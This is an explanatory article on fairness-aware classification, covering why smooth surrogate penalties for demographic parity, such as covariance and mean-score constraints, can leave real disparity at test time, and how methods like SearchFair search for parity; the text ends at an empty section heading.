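# Why training for demographic parity does not guarantee it at test time: surrogate losses, fairness metrics and the trade-off with accuracy

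## What is trained and what is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. In the simplest version there are two classes, such as loan applications to approve and loan applications to reject. In machine learning, engineers build a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its output fits the known outcomes of past cases. The resulting classifier may approve men far more often than women even if sex was never among its inputs, because other inputs, such as occupation or hours worked, contain much of the same information. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning concerned with limiting such differences between groups without giving up too much accuracy.

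Many methods for demographic parity add a term to the training objective that grows when two groups get different output. The optimiser needs this term to be smooth, but people later judge the classifier by counting its yes and no decisions in each group. The term can therefore be at its minimum while the groups still get yes decisions at different rates.

### Scores, decisions and the numbers people report

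Most classifiers give each person a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as an estimate of the probability that the person's true label is 1 (for example, that the borrower repays). The decision is yes if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and no otherwise. The error rate is the share of decisions that differ from the true labels.

Demographic parity requires that two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, whatever their true labels. The demographic parity disparity, or "the disparity" below, is the share of group A that receives a positive decision minus the share of group B that does. The arithmetic below uses its sign, though results usually give its absolute value. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) counts a classifier as fair when that absolute value stays within a limit the user picks. The paper gives 0.05 as an example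 and attributes the figure to British sex discrimination law of 1975.

Other criteria use the true labels. The equalised odds disparity is the difference between groups in true positive rates (the share of people with label 1 who get a yes) and in false positive rates (the share of people with label 0 who get one). A classifier can have one kind of disparity without the other. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B have label 1, a classifier that never errs has an equalised odds disparity of zero and a demographic parity disparity of 0.3.

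Researchers normally report accuracy and disparity together. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) evaluates a family of classifiers by how close their error and disparity come to the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which is the set of error and disparity pairs where neither number can fall without the other rising.

### Why the optimiser needs something smoother

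Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5 and a person with true label 1 has a score of 0.4. The decision is no, which is wrong. Raising the score to 0.45 leaves the error unchanged, but raising it to 0.501 removes it. The error is therefore a step function of the score. The disparity also changes in steps, because it too is computed by counting decisions.

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of the objective, which is how much the objective would change if the parameter moved a little. A step has zero slope on both sides and no defined slope at the jump. If the objective is the error rate or the disparity, almost every slope is therefore zero, and the parameters stay where they started. Mixed-integer programming, a form of exact search, can handle the steps directly, but Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out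 in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* that it requires too much computation for large datasets. Practitioners therefore train with a smooth function, called a surrogate, in place of the step.

For the error rate the usual surrogate is cross-entropy. For a person with true label y (1 or 0) and score s it equals

−[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)],

and the training loss is the average of this over everyone in the training data. A person with label 1 contributes −ln s, which is 0 at a score of 1, about 0.69 at a score of 0.5, and grows without limit as the score approaches 0. Many models do their arithmetic on the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), where the threshold of 0.5 becomes a threshold of 0. On that scale the slope of the cross-entropy is simply s − y. For someone with label 1 it is −0.6 at a score of 0.4 and still −0.01 at a score of 0.99, so there is always some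 direction in which to move.

Training minimises cross-entropy, but people report the error rate, and the two can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose ten people all have label 1 and the decision threshold is 0.5. The first classifier gives every person a score of 0.51, so its cross-entropy is −ln 0.51 = 0.673 and it makes no errors. The second gives nine people 0.99 and the tenth 0.4, so its cross-entropy is (9 × 0.010 + 0.916)/10 = 0.101 and it gets one person in ten wrong. The second classifier's cross-entropy is more than six times lower, although its error rate is higher. The first is not necessarily preferable, because a drop of 0.02 in its scores would turn all ten decisions into errors.

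### The fairness penalty and what it misses

The standard training objective for a fair classifier adds a second surrogate to the first:

cross-entropy + λ × fairness penalty.

The fairness penalty is a surrogate for the disparity, and its weight λ, zero or more, sets how much it counts. With a fairness constraint, training instead minimises cross-entropy subject to a limit on the disparity or its surrogate. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the sum of a loss and a weighted penalty as the typical objective for methods that act during training. The usual penalties it lists include measures of demographic parity, limits on the covariance between group and prediction, and adversarial terms, which involve another model trained to guess a person's group from the output.

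A natural penalty uses a group's mean score in place of the share of the group above the threshold. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains with a version for equalised odds. For each true label, this version adds up the absolute gaps between each group's mean predicted probability and the mean for everyone with that label. One of the comparison methods in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) instead adds the squared gaps between the groups' mean log-odds to the cross-entropy.

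Here are two groups of ten people for whom the mean score is a bad guide.

| | Scores | Mean score | Share of yes decisions | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | five at 0.6, five at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group B | two at 0.9, eight at 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.115 |

The mean scores are equal, so a penalty on their difference is zero. Yet the disparity at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.3, six times the British limit. Group B has two very high scores, while group A has five just above the threshold, and how far a score lies above the threshold affects the mean but not the decision. The penalty on log-odds does worse here. Group B's average log-odds is 0.115 higher than group A's, so gradient descent on this penalty would push A's scores up and B's down, even though B already gets fewer than half as many positive decisions.

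The penalty on mean scores is exact if a random draw replaces the threshold, so that a score of 0.6 brings a yes with probability 0.6. The expected share of yes decisions in a group is then its mean score, and the difference between the means is the expected disparity. Both groups in the table would expect five yes decisions out of ten. With groups this small, the actual difference would vary from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 0.21, but this variation shrinks as the groups grow. Random decisions are also less accurate. If a score of 0.6 is a correct probability, the threshold errs in 40% of such cases and the random draw in 48% (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). Hardly anyone decides about loans this way, and when decisions use a threshold, the penalty only approximates the disparity.

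The real disparity, computed from counts, can be used to choose the penalty weight λ, because gradient descent does not set λ and the choice needs no slopes. In *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, the penalty method trains a new model for each λ on a list, discards those that violate the fairness constraint, and chooses among the rest by their performance on validation data (data held back from training). But every model was trained with the surrogate, so if no λ on the list gives a model with a small disparity, this selection cannot produce one.

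### When minimising cross-entropy does minimise error

Despite the example of the ten people, minimizing cross-entropy can also minimize the error rate. All ten labels in the example are 1, so cross-entropy approaches its minimum as everyone's score approaches 1, and a classifier close to that minimum makes no errors. Neither classifier in the example had reached it. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) works out when minimizing a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy also minimizes the error rate.

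Let η be the probability that a person with given features has label 1. The decision with the fewest expected errors is yes if η is above one half and no if it is below. Now take any surrogate loss φ and a score α on a scale where the threshold is 0, such as the log-odds. The person's expected loss is

ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest expected loss achievable with a score on the wrong side of the threshold is strictly higher than the lowest achievable overall. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a sequence of classifiers approaches the minimum error rate whenever its surrogate loss approaches its minimum. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at the threshold with a negative slope. Cross-entropy, which on this scale is ln(1 + e^−α),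 has slope −1/2 there, so it is calibrated. This also follows directly from the fact that the expected cross-entropy for a person is lowest when the predicted probability equals η, which is above 0.5 exactly when yes is the better decision.

Some reasonable-looking losses fail. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^−2α up to the threshold and e^−α beyond it. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at the threshold, α = 0. For a person with η = 0.4, the kink puts the best score exactly on the threshold, although the right decision is no.

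The theorem assumes that we have the whole population, not a sample, and that the classifier can be any measurable function, so every kind of person can receive the score that suits them best. Real model classes are narrower. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows how much can go wrong when the classifier has to be linear, even with a single input, x. Suppose that of a hundred people, 45 are at x = 0.01 with label 1 and 45 are at x = −0.01 with label 0. The other ten are outliers, five at x = −1 with label 1 and five at x = 1 with label 0. The linear rule "yes if x is positive" makes ten errors. But as the slope of the linear score rises from zero, the cross-entropy falls only slightly for each of the ninety people near the middle, because x is tiny for them, and rises a hundred times as much for each outlier.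 The total falls only if the slope goes negative, so the linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy gets ninety people wrong. A model free to score each of the four positions separately would get everybody right. The paper proves that the problem affects every convex loss: however small the error of the best linear rule, as long as it is not zero, there are data on which the loss-minimising linear rule has an error rate near 1. This is a constructed worst case and is little evidence of how often ordinary data behave this way, but it does mean that calibration can't be cited as a guarantee for a simple model.

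A fairness penalty complicates the guarantee in another way, because it changes which decisions are best. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2024) shows this with two people, one from each group, and an objective computed from the actual yes/no decisions, without smoothing. The objective is (1 − λ) times the expected error rate plus λ times the absolute disparity. Suppose the two people have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 of having a positive label. Without a penalty, the best decisions are yes for the first and no for the second. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 0.44 for those decisions and 0.32 for yes to both, so yes to both becomes the optimum. The penalty is meant to change the optimum in this way. The relevant question is therefore whether minimising the smooth penalised objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the unsmoothed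 one, rather than whether the surrogate minimises error.

Song and colleagues answered this in November 2026 for a family of objectives with a signed penalty. For demographic parity, their theorem sets three conditions on the surrogates' slopes at the threshold. Two of them reduce to the old calibration test when the penalty's weight is zero. The third is new and requires the difference between the slope for a positive case and the slope for a negative case to be the same in the cross-entropy as in the fairness term. Because this condition ties the surrogates to each other, it is not enough for each one to behave suitably by itself.

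A common pair that meets these conditions is cross-entropy plus a weight λ times the covariance between group membership and log-odds. Write g for the probability that a person with given features belongs to group A, and π for A's share of the population. Predicting yes minimises the exact objective when η − λ(g − π) is above one half. The smooth objective is lowest when the score equals the same quantity, so the two agree if that quantity lies between 0 and 1, as a score must. If η = 0.1, g − π = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the quantity is −0.05. No score can equal that, and the smooth objective keeps falling as the optimiser pushes the person's log-odds towards minus infinity. The weight therefore has a maximum, which depends on the data. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the maximum was 1.1808, and the classifier's shortfall on the exact objective stayed small below it and rose steeply above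 it.

Within the permitted range, Song and colleagues also bound how much stopping training early can hurt. A model's shortfall on the exact objective is at most the square root of half its shortfall on the smooth one. This bound is loose, so a model within 0.02 of the smooth minimum, which most people would call well trained, may still be 0.1 away from the minimum of the exact objective.

The result is limited in three ways. It again allows the classifier to be any function, so the problem with linear rules remains. It guarantees the decisions at the minimum but not the value of the penalty, and even there the covariance can be far from the disparity. The penalty is also signed, so it does not reach its minimum at parity, and increasing its weight can close the difference and then open it in the other direction. On 150,000 consumer credit records, using a related objective aimed at equal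 true positive rates, Song and colleagues found an absolute difference of 0.127 with no penalty. The difference fell as the weight grew and later rose again.

### Adding up the disparity after training

Calibration concerns whether minimising the surrogate leads to the intended solution. A user whose trained model has a small penalty value also needs to know how large the disparity could still be in deployment. The upper bound on that disparity has four terms.

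- The value of the surrogate on the training data.
- The approximation gap: the disparity on the training data minus the value of the surrogate on the same data.
- The sampling gap: the disparity in the population the training data came from minus the disparity on the training data.
- The shift gap: the disparity in the population where the model is used minus the disparity in the population it was trained on.

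The surrogate value and the three gaps add up to the disparity in the population where the model is used. The surrogate value, the disparity on the training data and the disparity in the original population each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Suppose the twenty people in the table were the training data, the disparity in the population they came from is 0.25, and the disparity in the city where the bank then uses the model is 0.35. The surrogate value is 0 and the gaps are 0.30, −0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.35.

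This identity holds for any surrogate, but its terms are informative only if the surrogate is on the same scale as the disparity (for a squared penalty, this means using the difference before it is squared). The gaps have signs and can offset each other, so a small disparity on test data does not show that each gap is small. The disparity measured on a test set is also only an estimate, subject to sampling error.

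Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the approximation gap the "surrogate-fairness gap". They subtract the surrogate from the decision (1 or 0) for each person, average these differences within each group, and subtract group B's average from group A's. In the table, the differences in group A are 0.4 for five people and −0.4 for five, which average to 0. In group B they are 0.1 for two people and −0.4 for eight, which average to −0.3. The gap is therefore 0.3. For the gap to be zero, the average difference must be the same in both groups, but the surrogate does not have to match the step for every individual.

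The sampling gap depends mainly on the size of the groups. For a classifier fixed in advance, Yao and colleagues bound the variance of the measured disparity by (1/n_A + 1/n_B)/4, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in groups A and B. That allows a standard deviation of up to 0.22 with ten people in each group and 0.022 with a thousand. The bound does not cover a classifier measured on its own training data, because that classifier was not fixed in advance. Many published experiments have no shift gap because of how they are designed. Yao and colleagues, for example, split each of the standard datasets Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing at random, so the training and test data come from the same population.

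Training can also fail to reach the minimum of its own objective, which none of the three gaps describes. This failure shows up either in the first term, as a penalty larger than it had to be, or in the cross-entropy. Neural networks usually come with no guarantee of reaching the minimum, and fairness penalties add to the difficulty. Training normally uses small random batches, and Du and colleagues observe that a batch may not contain every group, which makes both the penalty and its gradient inaccurate. If a group makes up 5% of the data and a batch holds 32 people, about one batch in five contains nobody from the group. Squared penalties are also too high on average, even for a model whose group means are equal, because chance differences between the groups in a batch never cancel once squared. Du and colleagues propose updating the model with a running average of past gradients, so that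 a group missing from the current batch still has some influence on the next step.

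## Convex fairness constraints that can be met by unfair classifiers

Gradient descent can reliably minimise a convex objective, which is one where a straight line between two points on the graph never runs below the graph. Such a function has no higher valley where training could get stuck. The cross-entropy of a linear classifier is convex in the classifier's weights, but the disparity is not. From about 2015, several groups of researchers therefore constrained a convex surrogate for the disparity. They could solve the resulting training problem exactly, which ruled out the optimiser as a cause of any remaining disparity. The approximation gap between the surrogate and the actual disparity was still a possible cause, and this gap can be large.

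### Limits on covariance and on mean scores

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, proposed the best-known constraint of this kind. They wanted classifiers to satisfy the 80% rule from US employment practice, under which one group's rate of positive decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. They could not limit this ratio directly, because it is not convex and, like the disparity, changes only in steps. They limited the covariance between group and score instead. On a scale where the threshold is 0, write f_i for person i's score, z_i for the person's group (1 for A, 0 for B) and z̄ for group A's share of the N people in the training data. The constraint is

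−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) f_i ≤ c,

where the user picks c. The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the expression in the middle is linear in the weights and the constraint is convex. Zafar and colleagues used it with logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy, and with support vector machines, which minimise a different convex loss. The group appears only in the constraint, so the finished classifier does not need to know anyone's group.

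Collecting the terms for each group turns the covariance into

(n_A n_B / N²) × (mean score in A − mean score in B),

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state this as a theorem. The constraint thus puts the raw score where the disparity has a step function. The factor in front also affects what c means. With groups of equal size the factor is 1/4, so c = 0.01 permits a difference of 0.04 between the mean scores. If group A makes up 5% of the data, the factor is 0.0475 and the same c permits a difference of 0.21.

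Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, proposed nearly the same constraint for equal opportunity. Because equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, they compared the groups' mean scores only among people with label 1. Dropping the condition on the label gives the version for demographic parity, which differs from the covariance constraint only by a constant factor. They also showed that, for a linear classifier, changing the data can make the mean scores exactly equal. Their method picks one input whose mean differs between the groups, subtracts a suitable multiple of it from each of the other inputs so that their group means coincide, and then deletes it. Every linear classifier trained on the new inputs has equal mean scores in the two groups, but equal mean scores do not imply demographic parity.

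Zafar and colleagues did find that the ratio of positive decision rates rose towards 1 as they lowered c, both on the Adult data (1994 US census records, used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000) and on a bank's marketing data. But they had no proof of a link between the surrogate and this ratio, and wrote that "the relation between the two is only empirically observed".

### Why the intercept has no effect on the surrogate

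An intercept is a constant that a classifier adds to everyone's score. Adding 1.5 to all scores has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold by 1.5, so the intercept largely determines how many people get a yes. But it has no effect on either constraint. The difference in mean scores is Σ a_i f_i, where a_i is 1/n_A for each person in group A and −1/n_B for each person in group B. These coefficients sum to 1 over group A and −1 over group B, so adding b to every score changes the difference by b Σ a_i = 0. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) proved this for both constraints in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*.

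Here are two groups of four people under three different intercepts.

| Added to all scores | Scores in A | Scores in B | Difference in means | Disparity (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| −2 | −1, −1, −3, −3 | 1, −3, −3, −3 | 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The surrogate is zero in every row, but the disparity favours group A in the first row and group B in the last. In the middle row, the classifier reaches parity by giving everyone a positive decision. No intercept gives parity in this example unless all eight people get the same decision.

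Since the constraint does not depend on the intercept, cross-entropy alone determines the intercept. In logistic regression with an unregularised intercept, training ends with the mean predicted probability equal to the share of people with label 1 in the training data, however tight the fairness limit is. A bank that later raises its threshold because it has less money to lend will also change the disparity, but the value of the surrogate will stay the same.

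The surrogate depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on decisions. If everyone in group A scores 0.1 and everyone in group B scores −0.1, the mean scores differ by 0.2, but the disparity is 1, the largest possible. Multiplying all scores by ten raises the difference in means to 2 but changes no decisions. A limit of 0.05 on the difference in mean scores therefore does not correspond to any particular limit on the disparity.

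The constraint can also exclude fair classifiers. If group A scores 2 and −1 and group B scores 1 and −1, half of each group gets a positive decision, but the mean scores differ by 0.5. Zhang and colleagues drew one dataset where a linear surrogate is 0 and the disparity is 0.25, and another where the surrogate is 0.5 and the disparity is 0. The second dataset contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal rates of positive decisions make the covariance approximately zero on a large enough training set. The remark would hold if the scores had the same distribution in both groups, but equal rates only require the same share of each group to score above the threshold, which is a much weaker condition.

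Donini and colleagues offered a guarantee. Its version for demographic parity limits the absolute disparity to at most Δ, a correction term, plus half the absolute difference in mean scores. Δ is calculated by replacing each score with its sign (+1 or −1), taking the absolute difference between the mean sign and the mean score in each group, and averaging the two results. In the first row of the table, this difference is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so Δ is 0.25 and the bound equals the true disparity. Donini and colleagues reported small values of Δ on their datasets. Lohaus and colleagues objected that training does not keep Δ small, because a limit on Δ would not be convex. A user can compute Δ only once the classifier exists, and can then compute the disparity itself.

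### Flexible models and ordinary regularisation

A mean is easy to change by moving a few large values. How far a classifier can do this depends on its flexibility, and therefore on ordinary regularisation, a term in the training objective that grows with the size of the model's coefficients. This term is usually used to prevent overfitting and contains no information about groups. Below, β is its weight and λ is the weight of a fairness penalty.

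Lohaus and colleagues varied both β and the fairness limit on 1,000 training and 1,000 test records from Adult. They used a kernel classifier, which scores a person by a weighted sum of similarities to reference people from the training data. Similarity falls off quickly with distance under their Gaussian kernel, so the classifier can change its scores in one small region without affecting the rest. Every classifier was trained under the fairness limit, but tightening the limit reduced the test disparity only when β was large and had no effect when β was small. The disparity therefore also depended on β, though one would expect β to affect mainly the accuracy.

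For example, suppose that group B has 400 people in the training data and that its mean score is 0.5 below group A's. To equalise the means, the optimiser has to add 200 points in total to group B's scores. It can do this by adding 4 points to each of the scores of 50 people who are already correctly classified as positive. No decision changes, so the disparity stays the same. The hinge loss, which Lohaus and colleagues used, does not rise either, because for someone with label 1 it is the larger of zero and 1 minus the score. Cross-entropy would fall slightly.

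Only the regularisation term penalises this. If each coefficient affected one person's score and started near zero, raising 50 people's scores by 4 would increase the term by β × 50 × 4², or 800β. The increase is 0.0008 for β = 10⁻⁶, which is negligible beside a typical average loss of a few tenths, but 8 for β = 0.01. Raising all 400 people's scores by 0.5 would add only 100β, and would change the decision to yes for everyone less than 0.5 below the threshold. Strong regularisation thus favours the kind of change that affects decisions. A linear classifier with a few inputs is similarly restricted, because changing any weight moves many people's scores at once.

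Lohaus and colleagues then compared methods on six datasets. They required the mean scores to be exactly equal on the training data and chose β for accuracy. The table gives the average absolute disparity on test data over ten repetitions.

| Dataset | Linear, no constraint | Linear, covariance constraint | Gaussian kernel, no constraint | Gaussian kernel, covariance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
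| Adult | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dutch census | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| German Credit | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The constraint removed most of the disparity from the linear classifiers on four datasets but much less from the flexible ones. On Adult, the classifier with zero disparity had an error rate of 0.24, the same as predicting "no" for everyone, so its result is less impressive than it looks. A simple model is not always enough, as CelebA shows, where the task is to predict from 38 descriptive labels whether a celebrity is smiling in a photograph. The linear classifier kept a disparity of 0.21 on that dataset, although the groups' mean scores on test data differed by only about 0.02. On COMPAS, part of the flexible classifier's problem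 was instead that equal mean scores on the training data did not carry over to new data.

These results seem to conflict with those of Donini and colleagues, who used the same type of kernel and reduced the difference in true positive rates on Adult to 0.01. In the comparison by Lohaus and colleagues, the same constraint left a difference of 0.17. The choice of β probably explains much of this discrepancy. Donini and colleagues listed all settings whose accuracy was at least 90% of the best and took the one with the smallest difference in true positive rates, computed from actual decisions. When Lohaus and colleagues repeated their comparison with this rule, the linear constraints did much better, though they still failed on CelebA with a linear classifier.

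Lohaus and colleagues object to the selection rule because it makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness. The original experiments by Donini and colleagues suggest that both are needed. On the Adult dataset, without sex among the inputs, the selection rule reduced the difference only from 0.09 to 0.08 when the classifier had no constraint, but to 0.01 when it had one. This is consistent with the experiment with 1,000 records, in which the constraint worked only at some values of β, because a selection rule based on real decisions can find those values.

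More recent work has found the same weakness in neural networks. Khatti and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on law school records, both under a covariance limit. They found no simple way in either case to tell which limit would produce a desired ratio of positive decision rates. They attribute this to raw scores being unbounded. Yao and colleagues add that unbounded surrogates are less stable from sample to sample, which makes sense because one extreme score can shift a group's mean a long way. Surrogates bounded between 0 and 1, covered in the next section, avoid this but are not convex.

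### Bounding the disparity from above and below

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the constraints convex and still obtain a guarantee about the real disparity. Limiting the absolute disparity takes two constraints, an upper and a lower limit on the disparity. A single curved surrogate cannot make both convex, because if it makes one convex, it makes the other concave. In a second paper, from 2017, Zafar's group accepted a non-convex training problem, so their solver can stop at a local optimum. Zhang and colleagues instead used a different surrogate for each limit. Lohaus and colleagues know this method from a later conference paper by the same three researchers, with Wu as first author.

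They first rewrote the disparity as the share of group A that gets a yes, plus the share of group B that gets a no, minus 1. For the upper limit, they replaced the step function with a convex function that never lies below it, such as max(f + 1, 0) for a score f. For the lower limit, they used a concave function that never lies above it, such as min(f, 1). For group B, they applied both functions to −f, because a no means a score below zero. The disparity always lies between the two surrogates. For the first row of the table of eight people, the upper surrogate is 1.5 and the lower one is −1. These bounds are correct but useless, since every disparity lies between −1 and 1.

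The looseness in that example affects every classifier. For a score f between −1 and 1, the two functions are f + 1 and f, which differ by exactly 1, and outside that range they differ by more. Each surrogate adds the averages for the two groups, so the upper surrogate exceeds the lower one by at least 2. No classifier can therefore keep the upper surrogate below 0.05 and the lower one above −0.05. If the two limits are equal in size, the smallest that any classifier can meet is 1. When all scores are between −1 and 1, the upper surrogate is the difference in mean scores plus 1, so the intercept has no effect on it there either.

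Zhang and colleagues replaced the raw limits with a sharper bound, which they proved using the most extreme disparities possible on the data. The highest comes from a rule that predicts yes for everyone whose inputs make membership of group A more likely than average, and the lowest from the opposite rule. On Adult these extremes are 0.967 and −0.967. To guarantee a disparity of at most τ with the functions above, their formula allows the upper surrogate to reach τ + 1 − 0.967, or τ + 0.033, and the matching bound gives the same allowance on the other side. Both limits can hold at once only if τ is at least 0.967, and every classifier on Adult already has a disparity within that range without any constraint.

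Lohaus and colleagues encountered this problem with linear classifiers on a toy dataset of 600 points. No solution existed when the permitted disparity was 1.13 or less in both directions, although a disparity cannot exceed 1. When the limit was zero in one direction, even a limit of 1.95 in the other was infeasible. The surrogates may still be useful. In experiments on Adult and Dutch census data, Zhang and colleagues loosened the limits by varying amounts and reached smaller disparities than the covariance constraint did. But the limits had to be so loose that the theorem gave no useful guarantee, so the evidence that these classifiers are fair is their measured disparity.

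### SearchFair

One response is to look for a surrogate with a better guarantee. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, proposed one for which the trained model satisfies the real fairness constraint as the amount of training data grows. Lohaus and colleagues instead kept a convex surrogate and stopped relying on its value. Their method, SearchFair, minimises

loss + λ × signed surrogate + β × regularisation term.

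The surrogate has no absolute value around it, so reducing it always pushes decisions in the same direction, for example away from group A and towards group B. At λ = 0 the classifier has whatever disparity the data produce. As λ grows, the disparity falls to zero and then becomes negative, the same overshoot that Song and colleagues saw in consumer credit data with their own signed penalty. Some intermediate λ should therefore give parity, and SearchFair searches for it by counting actual decisions. This works even if the surrogate is a poor estimate of the disparity, provided that it pushes far enough in the right direction.

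The argument requires the disparity to change continuously with λ, since otherwise it could jump from positive to negative. Lohaus and colleagues proved that it does under six conditions, of which strong convexity is the most restrictive. Strong convexity means the objective curves upwards everywhere at least as much as some fixed parabola, so it has exactly one minimum. A squared regularisation term with positive β makes the objective strongly convex if the rest of it is convex. Together with the condition that the surrogate stays between −B and B, strong convexity limits how much the trained classifier can change with λ. The distance between the classifiers for weights λ and λ′ is at most √(8B/m) × √|λ − λ′|, where m measures the curvature.

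The other conditions ensure that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the disparity. The candidate classifiers must form a space with a notion of distance, and a person's score must vary continuously with the classifier. Each group's data must have a probability density, and no noticeable share of either group may score exactly zero, because those people would all switch decisions together. Under these conditions, if one λ produces a positive disparity and another a negative one, some λ between them produces zero disparity.

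The search itself has few steps.

1. Train with λ = 0 and record the sign of the disparity. If group A is favoured, use Zhang and colleagues' upper surrogate, and if group B is, the negative of their lower surrogate.
2. Train with λ = 1 and check that the sign has changed. If it has not, choose another range or another surrogate.
3. Train with the λ halfway between the two, and keep the half of the range where the sign changes.
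4. Repeat the halving, ten times in the experiments, which narrows λ down to about 0.001. Return whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller absolute disparity.

The theorem concerns disparity in the population, but the search can only use disparity in a sample, which changes in small steps and differs from the population value because of sampling error. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues proved separately that a fair and accurate classifier exists if people with the same label are similar enough to each other, by a margin that does not depend on group, but real data may not meet this condition.

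The next table has SearchFair's test results with the Gaussian kernel. The last column is the error rate of a classifier that gives everyone the same decision. Such a classifier satisfies demographic parity perfectly but has no practical use.

| Dataset | Disparity, SearchFair | Error, SearchFair | Error, no constraint | Error, same decision for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
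| Dutch census | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| CelebA | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| COMPAS | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| German Credit | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

SearchFair worked best on CelebA, where it reduced the disparity from 0.20 to 0.01 while adding two errors per hundred people. The result on the Dutch dataset was nearly as good. On all the datasets except German Credit, SearchFair's disparity with this kernel was far below that of the covariance constraint. Among the other methods compared, only a non-convex one by Cotter and colleagues did about as well. On German Credit, which had 700 training records, SearchFair left the disparity unchanged.

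On Adult and on Communities and Crime, however, SearchFair is hardly more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. Near-parity on Adult does not seem to require such low accuracy, since Khatti and colleagues report an error rate of 0.19 there for a neural network that satisfies the 80% rule. The comparison is loose, because their figure is for training data, the network had more inputs, and the 80% rule permits some disparity. Still, it suggests that a disparity of 0.01 is best judged alongside the error rate of the constant classifier. SearchFair also clearly failed when Lohaus and colleagues used it to equalize true positive rates on Communities and Crime. With the Gaussian kernel, it reduced the difference on the test data from 0.65 only to 0.30.

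*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) points out that SearchFair places strong conditions on the classifier and does not fit every model. A neural network breaks the main condition, because its loss is not convex in its weights. Two nearly equal values of λ, or two random starting points at the same λ, can lead to quite different networks. The disparity may then jump over zero, in which case the halving closes in on the jump and finds no fair network on either side. The search also takes a lot of computation, because its two initial runs and ten halvings train the model twelve times for every value of β.

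The theorem can still apply to a network if SearchFair trains only the last layer, because that layer is a linear classifier on the features from the earlier layers. The accuracy of any fair classifier found this way depends on features that the network learned without the fairness term.

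## Sigmoid penalties that imitate the decision threshold

A convex fairness penalty makes the training problem convex only if the cross-entropy is convex too. In a neural network the cross-entropy is not convex, so a convex penalty has less of an advantage. From 2020 on, several groups of researchers chose non-convex penalties that follow the step at the decision threshold more closely.

Each of these penalties applies a function φ to every person's score f, which is again on a scale with the threshold at 0, such as the log-odds. The surrogate disparity, S, is the mean of φ(f) in group A minus its mean in group B. If φ were the step function, S would equal the disparity, D. The table compares the main choices of φ with the step function at five scores.

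| Surrogate φ(f) | f = −3 | f = −0.1 | f = 0.1 | f = 3 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, f | −3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(3 max(0, f)) | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Log-sigmoid, ln(1 + e^f) | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 3.05 | 10.00 |
| Sigmoid, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Steep sigmoid, σ(16f) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

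### The hyperbolic tangent and the plain sigmoid

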